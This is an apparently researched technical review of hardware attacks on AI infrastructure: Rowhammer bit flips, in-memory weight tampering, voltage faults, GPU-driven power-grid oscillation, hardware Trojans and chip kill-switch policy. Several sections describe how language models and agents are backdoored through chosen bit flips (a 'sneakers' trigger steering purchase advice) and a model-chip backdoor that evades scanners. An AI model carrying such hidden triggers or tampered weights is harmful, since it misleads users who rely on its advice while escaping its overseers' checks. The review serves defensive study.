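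*ReaLM* leaves out memory faults on the grounds that ECC handles them effectively. That assumption is fair for most accidental faults, but GPUThor has since shown that it fails for deliberate attacks on at least one card. Random-flip experiments are most useful for judging accidents, such as the natural errors that operators find during training, because an attacker who could choose which bits to flip would not pick them at random.

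### Flips chosen to destroy accuracy

The method for choosing bits comes from work on image-recognition networks. A 2019 paper cited in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) called it "progressive bit search". According to *TFL* (2026), such a search finds the most damaging bits using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each weight would increase the model's error. The attacker needs a copy of the weights to calculate these gradients. In 2020, researchers combined a search of this kind with Rowhammer and flipped the chosen bits in real memory chips. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating and repairing such damage, reports that they needed between 2 and 24 flips to ruin networks of 11 designs whose weights were stored in a compact integer format. MobileNet V2, a small network designed for phones, lost more than 75% of its accuracy after two flips, while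 ResNet needed over 20. GPUHammer later reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% with one flip on a graphics card, a result Osborne (2026) also describes in *AI’s hidden attack surface*.

Language models have far more weights than these image networks, but a few chosen bit flips can still ruin their accuracy. GenBFA, a 2025 method, first finds the layer where changes do the most damage and then narrows the search to a few weights within it. *BitFlipScope* reports that flipping three of the roughly 64 billion bits in an 8-bit version of LLaMA 3 with 8 billion weights reduced its accuracy from 67.3% to 0%. The flips were made in software, and the search required access to the weights.

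An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, which suggests the model no longer produced usable answers. *SilentStriker* (2025) confirms that models damaged in this way often write incoherent text, so the operator can easily tell that something is wrong and reload the model.

*SilentStriker* looked for bit flips that make a model worse at its tasks while its text stays fluent. The attack needed about 50 flips, including in models with compact number formats. Keeping the damage hard to notice took many more flips than the three GenBFA needed.

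*SBFA* (2025) reduced the search to a single bit, and flipping it brought the accuracy of several language models close to zero in more than one number format. These results also come from models with chosen bits changed, and do not by themselves show that an attacker could reach those bits on a chip. The critical bits were spread over many layers and weight types, and the same flips did harm across different tasks. This spread helps an attacker, who needs to reach only one critical bit, and makes it harder for an operator to protect only a few sensitive layers.

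An attacker can download a model's weights if its developers publish them. *Invisible Hands* (2025) describes how an attacker could also target a private model, such as one a hospital or company has trained for itself, knowing only its design. The attacker takes a public model of the same design, uses any public dataset to find its most sensitive weights, and then targets the same positions in the private model. The paper names Rowhammer as a way to flip the bits, but the attacker chooses the positions in a separate, offline step.

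*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) adds evidence that positions carry over in this way. Developers often build vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on top of a published language model. The researchers chose single bits in the language models, then flipped the bits at the same positions in the vision-language models without searching again. In the configurations they tested, accuracy fell to half its original level or lower. The damage varied with the model and the method of choosing the bit, and some methods that used data did more harm than those that used none. Keeping a model's final weights secret is therefore weak protection if the model was built on a public one. It should protect better when the design is secret too, as it is for many commercial models.

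### Flips chosen to change particular answers

A more ambitious attacker wants the model to keep working but give false answers to certain questions. This is harder because the attacker must find changes that alter those answers without disturbing the others. *TFL* demonstrated this in language models with fewer than 50 bit flips and limited side effects on other prompts. Selected bit flips can also weaken the safeguards that developers train into a model.

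*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents, in which a language model works through a task in stages, each using the output of the one before. The attacker picks a trigger word or short phrase and looks for bit flips that change the agent's behavior only when it appears. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is "sneakers". A user who asks to buy sneakers gets a recommendation for Adidas sneakers, while requests without the word get normal answers. The trigger can also appear in the input to a later stage, which the user may never see.

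An operator who tests such a model on standard benchmarks could easily miss the change, because few or none of the test questions would contain the trigger. That makes this the most worrying form of silent corruption for anyone who relies on a model's advice. It is also the most demanding form, because the attacker must know the weights well enough to plan dozens of flips that work together, and a missing or extra flip could spoil the effect or make it visible. The tests show that a few dozen bits can encode a hidden change in behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could write those bits into a running GPU from a tenant's account.

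### Changing weights from inside the server

An attacker who controls part of the server can write whatever values they like, without depending on weak memory cells. Eclypsium, a firmware and hardware security company, demonstrated such an attack in *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report of 29 October 2026. The company gave the research to CNN in advance, and Lyngaas (2026) first reported it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

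Operators commonly check a model's files before loading them, for instance with a checksum or digital signature. Eclypsium changed the model after this check. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots* (2026) quotes the warning in Eclypsium's report that any component with enough privileges could change a loaded model "after the normal verification steps have completed". Such changes could affect the weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and other data in the memory of the host or the GPU. Checking the file on disk again would find nothing wrong because the file is unchanged, but repeated checksums of the weights in memory might detect changes to them.

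In one demonstration, the researchers altered weights remotely and made the model assign a higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a tampered model told a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate medical care. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. These two examples show that the method can change particular answers, but not how reliably it does so or how well the model retains its other abilities.

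The attack required considerable access. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish account that draws on CNN's reporting, says the attacker must get into either the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that handles the server's traffic and storage. Certain security settings must also be off. From the DPU, the attacker can read and change code and data in the machine's memory. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. Eclypsium briefed the NSA and CISA.

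The report also describes other targets, the easiest of which is the host, with its operating system and graphics drivers, according to Geller (2026) in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. The report warns that a subtle change could make a code-writing model choose unsafe components or weaken the checks on security certificates. Many attackers would value this more than a distorted forecast, because the flaws would end up in other people's programs.

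NVIDIA very probably partnered with Eclypsium on the demonstration, although the extent of its contribution is unclear. Eclypsium's own description of Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, states that "NVIDIA partnered with Eclypsium" on it, and International Business Times also reports a partnership. Kalaycı and 何 name NVIDIA as the maker of the platform that Eclypsium attacked and don't mention a partnership, but Eclypsium is the better source on its own project. 何 also reports NVIDIA's reply to the findings, which is compatible with a partnership because a manufacturer can help to test an attack and still dispute how much it threatens customers.

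According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block this route. Eclypsium says the value of such controls depends on how operators configure and use them, Kalaycı reports. The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest, because the attack needed protections to be off and NVIDIA says that switching them on stops it. The risk depends on how many operators have them on, and it is a concern that Ubuntu leaves the IOMMU off by default. An IOMMU can restrict a hijacked DPU, but it offers little protection against an intruder who already controls the host's operating system, which manages the IOMMU and the GPU driver.

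### From a chosen bit to a memory cell

A software search identifies a bit to change, such as the top bit of one weight in one layer, and a single command changes it in a copy of the model. A Rowhammer attacker can flip only weak memory cells, so the operator's system has to store the chosen bit in one of them. The memory system assigns space in whole pages, so the weak cell must be at the same position in its page of memory as the chosen bit is in its page of the model's data. The cell must also flip in the right direction, and a given cell usually flips in only one direction.

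The GPUThor results allow a rough estimate of an attacker's chances of flipping a chosen bit. About 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 means that one bit in 75,000 is weak, and perhaps one in 150,000 flips in the direction the attacker needs. If the driver assigns memory in 4-kilobyte pages, the card's 48 gigabytes hold 12.6 million pages, and around 80 of them should have a suitable weak cell at the position of any given bit. GPUs also use 2-megabyte pages. The card holds only about 24,600 of these, and the expected number with a suitable cell is 0.16, so most chosen bits could not be flipped anywhere on the card. Mapping all the weak cells would take more than a year at the researchers' pace of one bank per day.

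These odds favour attackers who only want to ruin a model, because they can choose from many more bits than those who need specific ones. With the larger pages, the chance that three specific bits in different pages all have a suitable cell is about one in 300, and for 50 specific bits it is practically zero. In an FP16 model, flipping the top exponent bit of any one of a great many weights may be enough to ruin it, which is how GPUHammer could ruin image networks on a card where it had found only eight flips. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* likewise argues that one vulnerable bit may be easier to hit in hardware than several.

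ECC makes precise attacks harder still. It corrects a single chosen flip, and any combination of flips that gets past it would almost certainly change bits the search never selected. A subtle change to particular answers is therefore much more likely to come from an intruder who can write directly to the server's memory, as Eclypsium did, than from a tenant using Rowhammer.

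## Power, voltage and side-channel experiments

An attacker can interfere with a chip's power supply or clock to disturb a model's arithmetic without changing its stored weights. The disturbance may last only a few billionths of a second, so the damage depends on what the chip is doing at that moment. Side channels can help the attacker time the disturbance.

### Using a side channel to time an attack

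GPUBreach relied on timing, but an attacker can also measure power use to tell which part of a neural network is running. A layer that multiplies many numbers makes the supply voltage fluctuate more than a layer that only compares them.

Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021), in *DeepStrike*, exploited this on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits users can configure. Cloud companies rent out FPGAs for AI work. The attacker's and victim's circuits were on separate parts of the same chip but drew power through the same wiring. The attacker did not know how the victim had built its AI model and could not see the model's inputs or outputs.

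The attacker's part of the chip contained a sensor for small voltage changes. Different layers of the victim's neural network produced clearly different voltage patterns, with a pause between layers. Once the sensor had detected the start of a run, another circuit drew 10-nanosecond bursts of power during a chosen layer. Each burst lowered the voltage across the chip and could cause errors in the victim's arithmetic. The victim was LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and its accuracy was 96.17% before the attack. With 4,500 bursts during the most sensitive layer, accuracy fell by up to 14%. Equally intense bursts at random times reduced accuracy much less.

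The damage was modest, and the experiment used a very small model on a development board that stood in for a cloud server. GPU tenants could not copy the method directly, because they can run programs on a GPU but cannot add circuits to it.

An attacker with a probe next to the chip can see much finer detail. *SNIFF* (2020) recorded the electromagnetic emissions of a microcontroller, a simple processor for small devices, while it ran a four-layer network. The trace showed each of the 20 multiplications for a single neuron, so an attacker could aim a fault at any one of them. An AI accelerator carries out thousands of multiplications at once, which would make individual ones far harder to separate.

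Side channels can also help to identify the model. Luo and colleagues suggest building a library of voltage patterns for layers of different types and sizes. For the attack on private models in *Invisible Hands*, the attacker must first know the model's design.

### Too little voltage or too little time

In each step of a processor's clock, signals pass through chains of logic gates, and the chip stores the results at the end. Gates switch more slowly at lower voltage. Suppose a step lasts 600 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the slowest chain needs 550. If a drop in voltage increases that chain's delay to 650, the chip stores the value before it has settled, and some bits may be wrong. Speeding up the clock so that each step lasts 500 picoseconds causes the same problem.

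*Faults That Fortify* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the probability of such a fault:

probability ≈ e^(−β(V − Vmin))

Here V is the supply voltage, Vmin is the voltage at which the formula makes a fault certain, and β is a constant that sets how steeply the risk rises. Equal cuts in voltage multiply the risk by the same factor. If a cut of 10 millivolts doubles the risk, a cut of 100 millivolts multiplies it by about 1,000. An attacker therefore has only a narrow range of voltages between those that cause no faults and those that cause so many that the chip crashes.

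Software can change a GPU's voltage and clock speed to save energy. The power a circuit uses for switching is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% saves about 19% of that power.

In *Lightning*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2021) used these controls to attack image-recognition networks on three NVIDIA consumer GPUs. They assumed the attacker controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among virtual machines, and through it the GPU driver. In their scenario, the cloud's protections stop the attacker from accessing the victim's memory but not from changing the GPU's power settings.

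Faults at random moments reduced accuracy by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points. The team then used gradients to find the most sensitive calculations and aimed up to ten faults at them. Average accuracy fell from about 98% to 31% when they chose the targets separately for each image, and to 37% when they used the same targets for every image. They also made LeNet-5 give a particular wrong digit in 67.9% of attempts. Lowering the voltage alone or raising the clock speed alone mostly made the GPU crash or freeze, which is enough for an attacker who only wants denial of service. Doing both together worked much better for causing faults.

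These were small networks on ordinary PCs set up to imitate a cloud, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on large language models running on data-centre GPUs. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes a similar attack earlier than *Lightning*, called "overdrive", in which the host sent the GPU voltage and clock settings outside its specifications. Qiu and colleagues also mention an attack on encryption running on an AMD GPU, so the problem is not limited to NVIDIA.

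Anyone who controls the host can already stop a GPU, so voltage faults matter mainly where confidential computing protects the victim's memory but leaves the host in control of the power settings. Qiu and colleagues recommended that the GPU's circuits accept only safe combinations of voltage and clock speed, because an attacker who controls the driver could remove any limits the driver enforces. Three years later, the survey still reported "a lack of safeguards in GPU power management". It is unclear whether NVIDIA or AMD has restricted these settings since then.

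### Bit2Watt: making the power draw oscillate

A tenant usually can't set a GPU's voltage but can vary its power draw by changing its workload. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, Zhejiang University, July 2026) examines whether a paying customer could use this to disturb a data centre's electricity supply and, through it, the computing.

The researchers tested two ways of switching a graphics card rapidly between intense calculation and near-idleness. One was a purpose-built program. The other hid the switching inside the training of GPT-2, an older language model, where a provider would find it harder to recognise. They measured the result on the 12-volt lines that feed the card.

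| GPU | Purpose-built program: frequency and size of swing | Hidden in training: frequency and size of swing |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 | 1,500 Hz, 103 W | 1,200 Hz, 134 W |
| RTX 3080 | 2,000 Hz, 157 W | 1,800 Hz, 225 W |
| RTX 3090 | 5,000 Hz, 204 W | 2,000 Hz, 265 W |
| RTX 4090 | 6,000 Hz, 248 W | 3,000 Hz, 355 W |
| V100 | 3,000 Hz, 124 W | 2,000 Hz, 210 W |
| A100 | 5,000 Hz, 135 W | 3,000 Hz, 215 W |

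Training produced larger but slower swings, and the researchers could not set their frequency precisely.

Fast swings are a particular concern where solar panels and batteries supply much of the electricity. These feed the grid through inverters, electronic converters without the heavy spinning parts that help a conventional generator resist sudden changes. When the researchers tested an inverter at frequencies up to 10,000 Hz, it reacted especially strongly at certain high frequencies.

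GPU servers make the problem worse because they draw nearly constant power even when the supply voltage changes. In a room with about 100 GPUs, the researchers lowered the voltage from 225 to 195 volts, and power changed by only about 1%. To keep power constant at the lower voltage, the servers have to draw about 15% more current, which pulls the voltage down further.

The researchers then built a small grid with six GPUs, household appliances, a solar simulator and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed unit that keeps servers running during a power cut. The set-up drew about 8 kilowatts, some 40% of it solar. The servers' power supplies absorbed most of the high-frequency swings, but some still reached the UPS, which turned them into lower-frequency distortion, mainly between 200 and 700 Hz. Ripple in the UPS's internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the recommended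 limit. The paper reports no shutdown in this test.

### The simulated grid and the 46.8% figure

The most widely reported result comes from a simulation by Ji and colleagues of a local grid with a 1-megawatt load, about a quarter of it GPUs. The simulation assumed that 1,000 RTX 3090 cards pulsed in perfect unison. Total harmonic distortion of the current reached 46.8% when solar panels and batteries supplied 90% of the power, and 19.6% when they supplied 10%. Both figures exceed the 13% guideline that the paper cites.

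Mains current should follow a smooth wave, at 50 cycles per second in this model. Any repeating distorted wave is the sum of that basic wave and others at multiples of its frequency, called harmonics. Total harmonic distortion compares their strengths:

distortion = √(I₂² + I₃² + I₄² + …) ÷ I₁

I₁ is the current at the basic frequency, I₂ the current at twice that frequency, and so on. If I₁ is 100 amperes, distortion of 46.8% means the harmonics together amount to 46.8 amperes. Because the squares add, the total current is √(100² + 46.8²), or about 110 amperes. Heating in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so it rises by about 22%. The paper wrongly describes the 46.8% as nearly half the current going to waste, and The Next Web's *A cloud tenant could rattle the power grid* (2026) repeats the mistake.

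In the same simulation, the damping ratio fell to −0.27. A negative ratio means that a disturbance grows instead of dying away, until something limits it or protective equipment disconnects the load. Another simulation, of the European transmission network, ended with about 81% of the load cut off, but it began with a disturbance equal to 2% of the network's total load, far more than 1,000 GPUs could cause.

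The load formula printed in the paper also makes the GPUs' combined power negative for part of each cycle, which would mean they feed electricity back into the grid. GPUs cannot do this, so unless the formula is a misprint, the simulated load does not represent real cards.

### From six GPUs to a thousand

Ji and colleagues did not demonstrate the last step, in which the disturbed supply interrupts the computing. They inferred it from heating estimates and the standard behaviour of protective relays. One such relay would disconnect a circuit within about two seconds if the current doubled, but the distortion in their worst case raises the current by only about 10%. Real equipment may also be more tolerant. Main switchboards at Meta can carry twice their rated load for about 30 seconds before they trip, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani,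 Piga and colleagues, 2026).

Keeping the GPUs in step is another obstacle. At 2,000 Hz, one cycle lasts 500 microseconds. *Bit2Watt* estimates that timing errors of around 100 microseconds would weaken the combined swing by about 20%, and that higher frequencies leave less room for error. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) synchronised 20 computers in one laboratory over an ordinary network, but aligned them only to within 100 milliseconds, or 200 cycles at 2,000 Hz. Dedicated clusters can have much better clocks, but nobody has shown a large rented fleet pulsing together at these frequencies.

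Money is a smaller obstacle. *Bit2Watt* quotes rental prices of $0.39 to $2.99 per GPU per hour, so 1,000 GPUs would cost $390 to $2,990 for an hour, and the attack might need only minutes. The customer would still have to get them all at one site, on a small grid with a lot of solar power, despite providers' per-account limits.

Alexakis and colleagues argue that a facility's power electronics largely absorb kilohertz swings in load, and that swings below 10 Hz are more dangerous because they pass through to the wider grid. With permission, they made part of a large supercomputer alternate between high and low load once a second. The mains voltage at their laboratory, about a kilometre away, oscillated by 0.2 volts at the same rate. This is good evidence that a computing load can affect the mains voltage outside its building, but the effect was tiny, and the test used CPUs because no GPUs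 were available. Their simulations suggest that far larger swings could strain generators.

### Strain without an attacker

Ordinary training already causes power swings on this slower scale. Thousands of GPUs calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the power draw of an NVIDIA H100 can fall by 80% within milliseconds during such a pause, and estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might drop from 35 megawatts to 7. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* warns that swings in its cloud can reach hundreds of megawatts, stress transformers and trip protective equipment.

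For *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power specialists, almost all of whom said the physical strain was evident. Some operators had to replace smoothing batteries within months or even weeks. One person said gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks. Another, involved in financing data centres, said uptime at some sites was closer to 80% than to the round-the-clock operation investors expect. Several of these accounts are anonymous, and the companies have an interest in keeping such failures quiet, so it is hard to know how common the failures are.

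Still, these reports make power-related denial of service more plausible than the *Bit2Watt* simulation does alone. They concern slow swings in very large jobs, however, and don't show that kilohertz swings from a tenant would do the same damage. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) found in simulations that training loads fluctuating about once a second could set off oscillations across a grid. They had to estimate the loads because no measurements from the newest data centres were public.

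An intruder who took over the controllers for backup power or cooling could cause an outage more directly. Udinmwen (2026), in *Flaws in UPS & HVAC systems could collapse an entire data center operation*, reports flaws in such equipment.

### Smoothing the load and finding its source

The cheapest way to smooth a power load is to give GPUs meaningless calculations during pauses. Ardestani and colleagues ran a program that does this on a very large training cluster at Meta, where it removed the power swings caused by training and reduced performance by less than 3%. But the program wastes electricity, and a malicious tenant could leave it off because it runs as part of the tenant's own job. Smoothing built into the GPU's firmware would be harder to avoid. NVIDIA offers a version of this, according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026).

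Hardware buffers work without the customer's cooperation. Capacitors absorb very short swings, and batteries cover longer ones. Jensen and colleagues combined a passive filter with a battery in a 10-kilowatt prototype for a server rack, which turned sudden drops in power into gradual changes lasting tens of seconds. The filter handles changes lasting up to about 50 milliseconds, and a *Bit2Watt* cycle lasts less than one millisecond, so the filter should absorb most of the attack before it reaches the UPS, though nobody has tested this.

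Detecting the attack is harder because a monitor has to take more than 10,000 readings a second to record a 5,000 Hz swing properly. Ji and colleagues found that NVIDIA's standard monitoring software could take only 450 readings a second, the BMC 1,000 and a rack's power meter one. Dedicated sensors on the power lines detected the attack much more reliably, but routine monitoring doesn't include them.

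Slower swings are easier to trace to the jobs causing them. Alexakis and colleagues did this by comparing each job's power draw with the whole facility's, then delayed some of the jobs so that one job's peaks filled another's troughs. This reduced the oscillation by 84% on a 9-kilowatt test rig whose readings were scaled up to represent a 1-gigawatt data centre. The rig used CPUs to imitate GPU training, and scaling up its readings more than 100,000 times assumes that a real facility would behave like 20 small computers. The method can't distinguish an attacker from a customer with inefficient training code, but an operator can delay either one's jobs without knowing which it is.

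## Chips altered during manufacture or built with an off-switch

Bit flips and voltage faults disturb chips that were built correctly, but a supplier can also secretly build a fault into a chip, as a hardware Trojan. A manufacturer or government could also openly add a control that can prevent the chip from running. An attacker who took over that control could stop many chips without damaging them.

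### Triggers and payloads

A hardware Trojan usually has two parts. The trigger detects a rare condition, such as a particular pattern of data or a certain number of calculations. The payload can then, for example, change a result, leak a secret or stop the chip. Until the condition occurs, the chip gives the same results as one without the Trojan.

Companies test finished chips by feeding in data and comparing the output with the correct result. This usually catches broken circuits, which fail often, but often misses malicious circuits that stay dormant until triggered. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion random values a second would take 585 years on average to find it. A 32-bit value would take about four seconds, so an attacker has good reason to choose a very rare condition. Short tests also can't set off a trigger that activates only after months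 of use.

Engineers can also compare a chip's power use and speed with those of a trusted chip, but the normal variation between chips can hide a small Trojan. Examining the circuits under a microscope is more thorough, but it usually destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample.

### A backdoor split between model and chip

*HAMLOCK*, published in October 2025, describes an attack that alters both a model and the chip it runs on. The attacker changes up to three of the model's neurons (units that each calculate one number) so that they produce unusually large values when an image contains a small square. The model still classifies the image correctly on ordinary hardware, but the altered chip has one circuit that detects the large values and another that raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others.

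The Trojan can be very small because the model handles the difficult task of recognising the square. Splitting the attack between the model and the chip also defeats programs that scan models for backdoors. One such program searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answer, but in this attack no pattern does so until the model runs on the altered chip. Two scanners detected none of the altered models.

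The researchers tested the attack on four sets of images, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. With one altered neuron, the Trojan produced the attacker's answer every time. With three, which are harder to find in the model, it succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases. Without the Trojan, the same images led to the attacker's answer at most 0.6% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by less than three percentage points.

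The circuits added at most 0.1% to the chip's area. They increased power use by almost nothing in two of the three chip designs, but by 1.1% to 3.4% in the third, which was very compact. The researchers call the Trojan undetectable, but they did not run any hardware tests to look for it, arguing that its small size would make such tests impractical. They also did not manufacture a chip. Their area and power figures come from design software set to a 45-nanometre process, which is far older than the processes used for current data-centre accelerators.

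The attack is meant for custom chips in small devices and vehicles, and the researchers exclude GPUs. The maker of a custom chip for a single model knows which circuit will calculate each neuron. On an accelerator that runs many models, the attacker would also have to control the compiler, the software that assigns calculations to circuits. Someone who controls the chip, the compiler and the model has easier ways to corrupt an answer, although few would be so hard to trace. For example, a simple counter could keep the Trojan dormant until a vehicle had driven a certain distance, and the failure would look like ordinary wear.

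### Adders wired to wear out

A supplier can also sabotage a chip without adding any circuits. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026), Heidary and Joardar rearrange the wiring of a multiplier so that it works correctly when new and fails after a few years.

Transistors slow down with use, and some wear faster the longer they stay switched on. A multiplier contains many adders. Swapping an adder's inputs doesn't change the sum, because A + B = B + A, but it does change which transistors stay on longest. The attacker swaps input wires in selected adders to concentrate the wear on a few transistors along the slowest paths through the multiplier. Eventually those paths become too slow, which causes the same timing errors as a drop in voltage.

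Manufacturers leave a safety margin for normal ageing. Heidary and Joardar assumed a margin large enough for four years of ageing, so the models' accuracy barely changed at first. After four simulated years, an 8-bit multiplier with every adder rewired was too slow for 16% of all possible inputs. Darknet, an image-recognition network, lost 55 percentage points of accuracy. BERT, an older language model, lost 15 points, but its task had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

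Rewiring only the slowest path caused errors for just 3% of inputs, but Darknet's accuracy fell by 40 points. A network performs millions of multiplications for each image, so a 3% error rate produces 30,000 wrong results per million.

These results also come entirely from simulation. The rewiring adds virtually no area and causes no wrong outputs during testing, which makes it in some ways harder to detect than a conventional Trojan. But the attacker can't choose the day the errors begin, and an operator who noticed them could probably restore correct results by running the chip more slowly. The method would be much more useful for ruining a competitor's reputation than for extortion.

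### Trojans outside the laboratory

No one has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. To argue that the threat is realistic, *HAMLOCK* cites documented backdoors in a military-grade FPGA and in a module that protects a device's start-up, but neither is a clear example of a Trojan. The first, described in 2012, was an undocumented way into the chip that the manufacturer may have kept for its own testing. The second, from 2019, was a weakness in Cisco's start-up protection that let researchers alter the configuration of an FPGA. Both cases suggest that hidden access can remain in products after they go on sale, but they are not evidence that a chip factory planted it.

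The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has a practical way to inspect large numbers of GPUs. Still, an attacker would need to corrupt a chip maker or one of its suppliers, risk destroying a very valuable business, and wait years for the chip to reach its target, so stealing an administrator's password would be far easier.

### How a licence could stop a chip

A licence check relies on digital signatures. The manufacturer keeps a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Each chip contains the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. A licence is a signed message that names one chip and states how much computing it may do. When the chip uses up this allowance, it slows down or stops until the owner installs another licence.

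A location check can be part of this system, with the manufacturer renewing a licence only if the chip is in a permitted country. A location check can also work without a licence, in which case the chip reports its location and keeps working wherever it is.

The most promising way to verify a location is to time a reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its own private key and sends it back. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

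maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply in time. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a chip can seem closer only if somebody has copied its private key and replies from a computer near the server.

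These designs create different risks.

| Design | If the check fails | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location report only | The chip keeps working and somebody receives an alert | Fake a location or learn where chips are |
| Expiring licence | The chip slows down or stops when its allowance runs out | Block renewals, or issue licences for smuggled chips |
| Signed stop command | The chip stops when it receives the command | Stop every reachable chip that accepts the key |

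A company that issues expiring licences for chips can stop the chips by refusing to renew the licences. Suppose 100,000 chips need a new licence every 30 days, with renewals spread evenly over that period. If the company stopped renewing licences, about 3,300 chips would stop working each day, and all of them would stop within 30 days. An attacker could cause the same outage by keeping the licensing service offline or by encrypting the only copies of the private key used to sign licences. An extortionist could therefore threaten all of the company's customers by breaking into the company alone.

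Someone who stole a copy of the licence-signing key could create licences for smuggled chips, but the issuer would still have the key and could keep renewing everyone else's licences. The thief could halt chips only if they were designed to obey stop commands signed with that key, or to accept firmware approved with it. In either case, a single theft could affect every chip that accepts the key's signatures, and the thief could demand payment for restarting them. Recovery would be especially slow if the manufacturer had built the matching public key permanently into the circuits, because no software update could replace it.

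### The case for built-in limits

Two American research organisations, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), published proposals for controls of this kind in January 2024. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which opposes the proposals, RAND suggested offline licences that limit how much processing a chip may do. RAND also suggested limiting how many other chips, and which ones, a chip can communicate with. Training the largest models takes thousands of connected chips, so the second limit could make a chip much less useful for a secret training project while leaving it useful for smaller jobs.

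The main argument for such controls is that export rules are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports chip tracking, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of restricted NVIDIA chips into China in three months, and says the US export-control office can't keep up with diversion on this scale. Inspectors have to find a smuggled chip before they can act, but an expired licence would make the chip nearly worthless wherever it was, so buyers would have less reason to pay smugglers for it.

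Better enforcement might also allow more legal trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that, without location verification, officials must choose between broad restrictions that push customers towards Chinese chips and larger exports that let smugglers divert many chips. The argument depends only on chips reporting their location, not on an off-switch.

Supporters answer the fear of abuse by noting that an offline licence needs no permanent connection through which a stranger could send commands, and that a licence naming one chip is useless on another. CNAS argued that controls on chips need neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors. Long licences would give an operator time to arrange a replacement if the issuer failed, though they would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

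An issuer could also divide the signing power among several organisations. Suppose five each hold part of the key and any three can sign together. If each part has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about

10 × 0.01³ = 1 in 100,000

compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The issuer could also keep working after losing two parts. In practice the thefts might not be independent, since the five organisations could all use the same faulty software. Splitting the key also does nothing about a mistake in the chip's own licence check.

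### The case against off-switches

In August 2025 NVIDIA published a post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs have no such features and should not have them. His main argument was that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, which attackers would eventually try to exploit, and that good security means removing vulnerabilities and never adding them on purpose. GPUs run in hospital scanners as well as data centres, so a misused off-switch could endanger people who have nothing to do with smuggling. Reber rejected the comparison with smartphone features for remotely locating or erasing a phone, because those are optional and controlled by the owner.

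The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that manufacturers sell the same chips to the United States and its allies. A flaw in a control meant for smuggled chips could therefore expose government and military systems, and old chips might keep the flaw for years. The extra components could also reduce performance and make foreign customers look for other suppliers.

Both NVIDIA and the Center cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. In 1994, the AT&T researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let people use the chip's encryption while keeping the government out. The Center wrongly says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the government's back door. Clipper is therefore better evidence that determined users can evade a built-in control than that criminals can take it over.

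NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this dispute. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the company led a successful lobbying effort in 2025 to remove another export measure from the annual defence bill. NVIDIA's security argument against stop commands is still strong. Its argument against location reports is weaker because they leave the chip running, although badly written reporting software could still let an intruder in.

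NVIDIA already signs the firmware for its data-centre GPUs, so the theft of a signing key could do great damage even without an off-switch. But an operator can usually delay a suspicious firmware update, whereas an expired licence would stop the chip without anyone installing anything. An off-switch would therefore make operators more dependent on the manufacturer.

### The H20 inquiry

On 31 July 2025, a few days before NVIDIA's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain alleged back-door security risks and provide supporting documents. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and claims by American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips was already mature.

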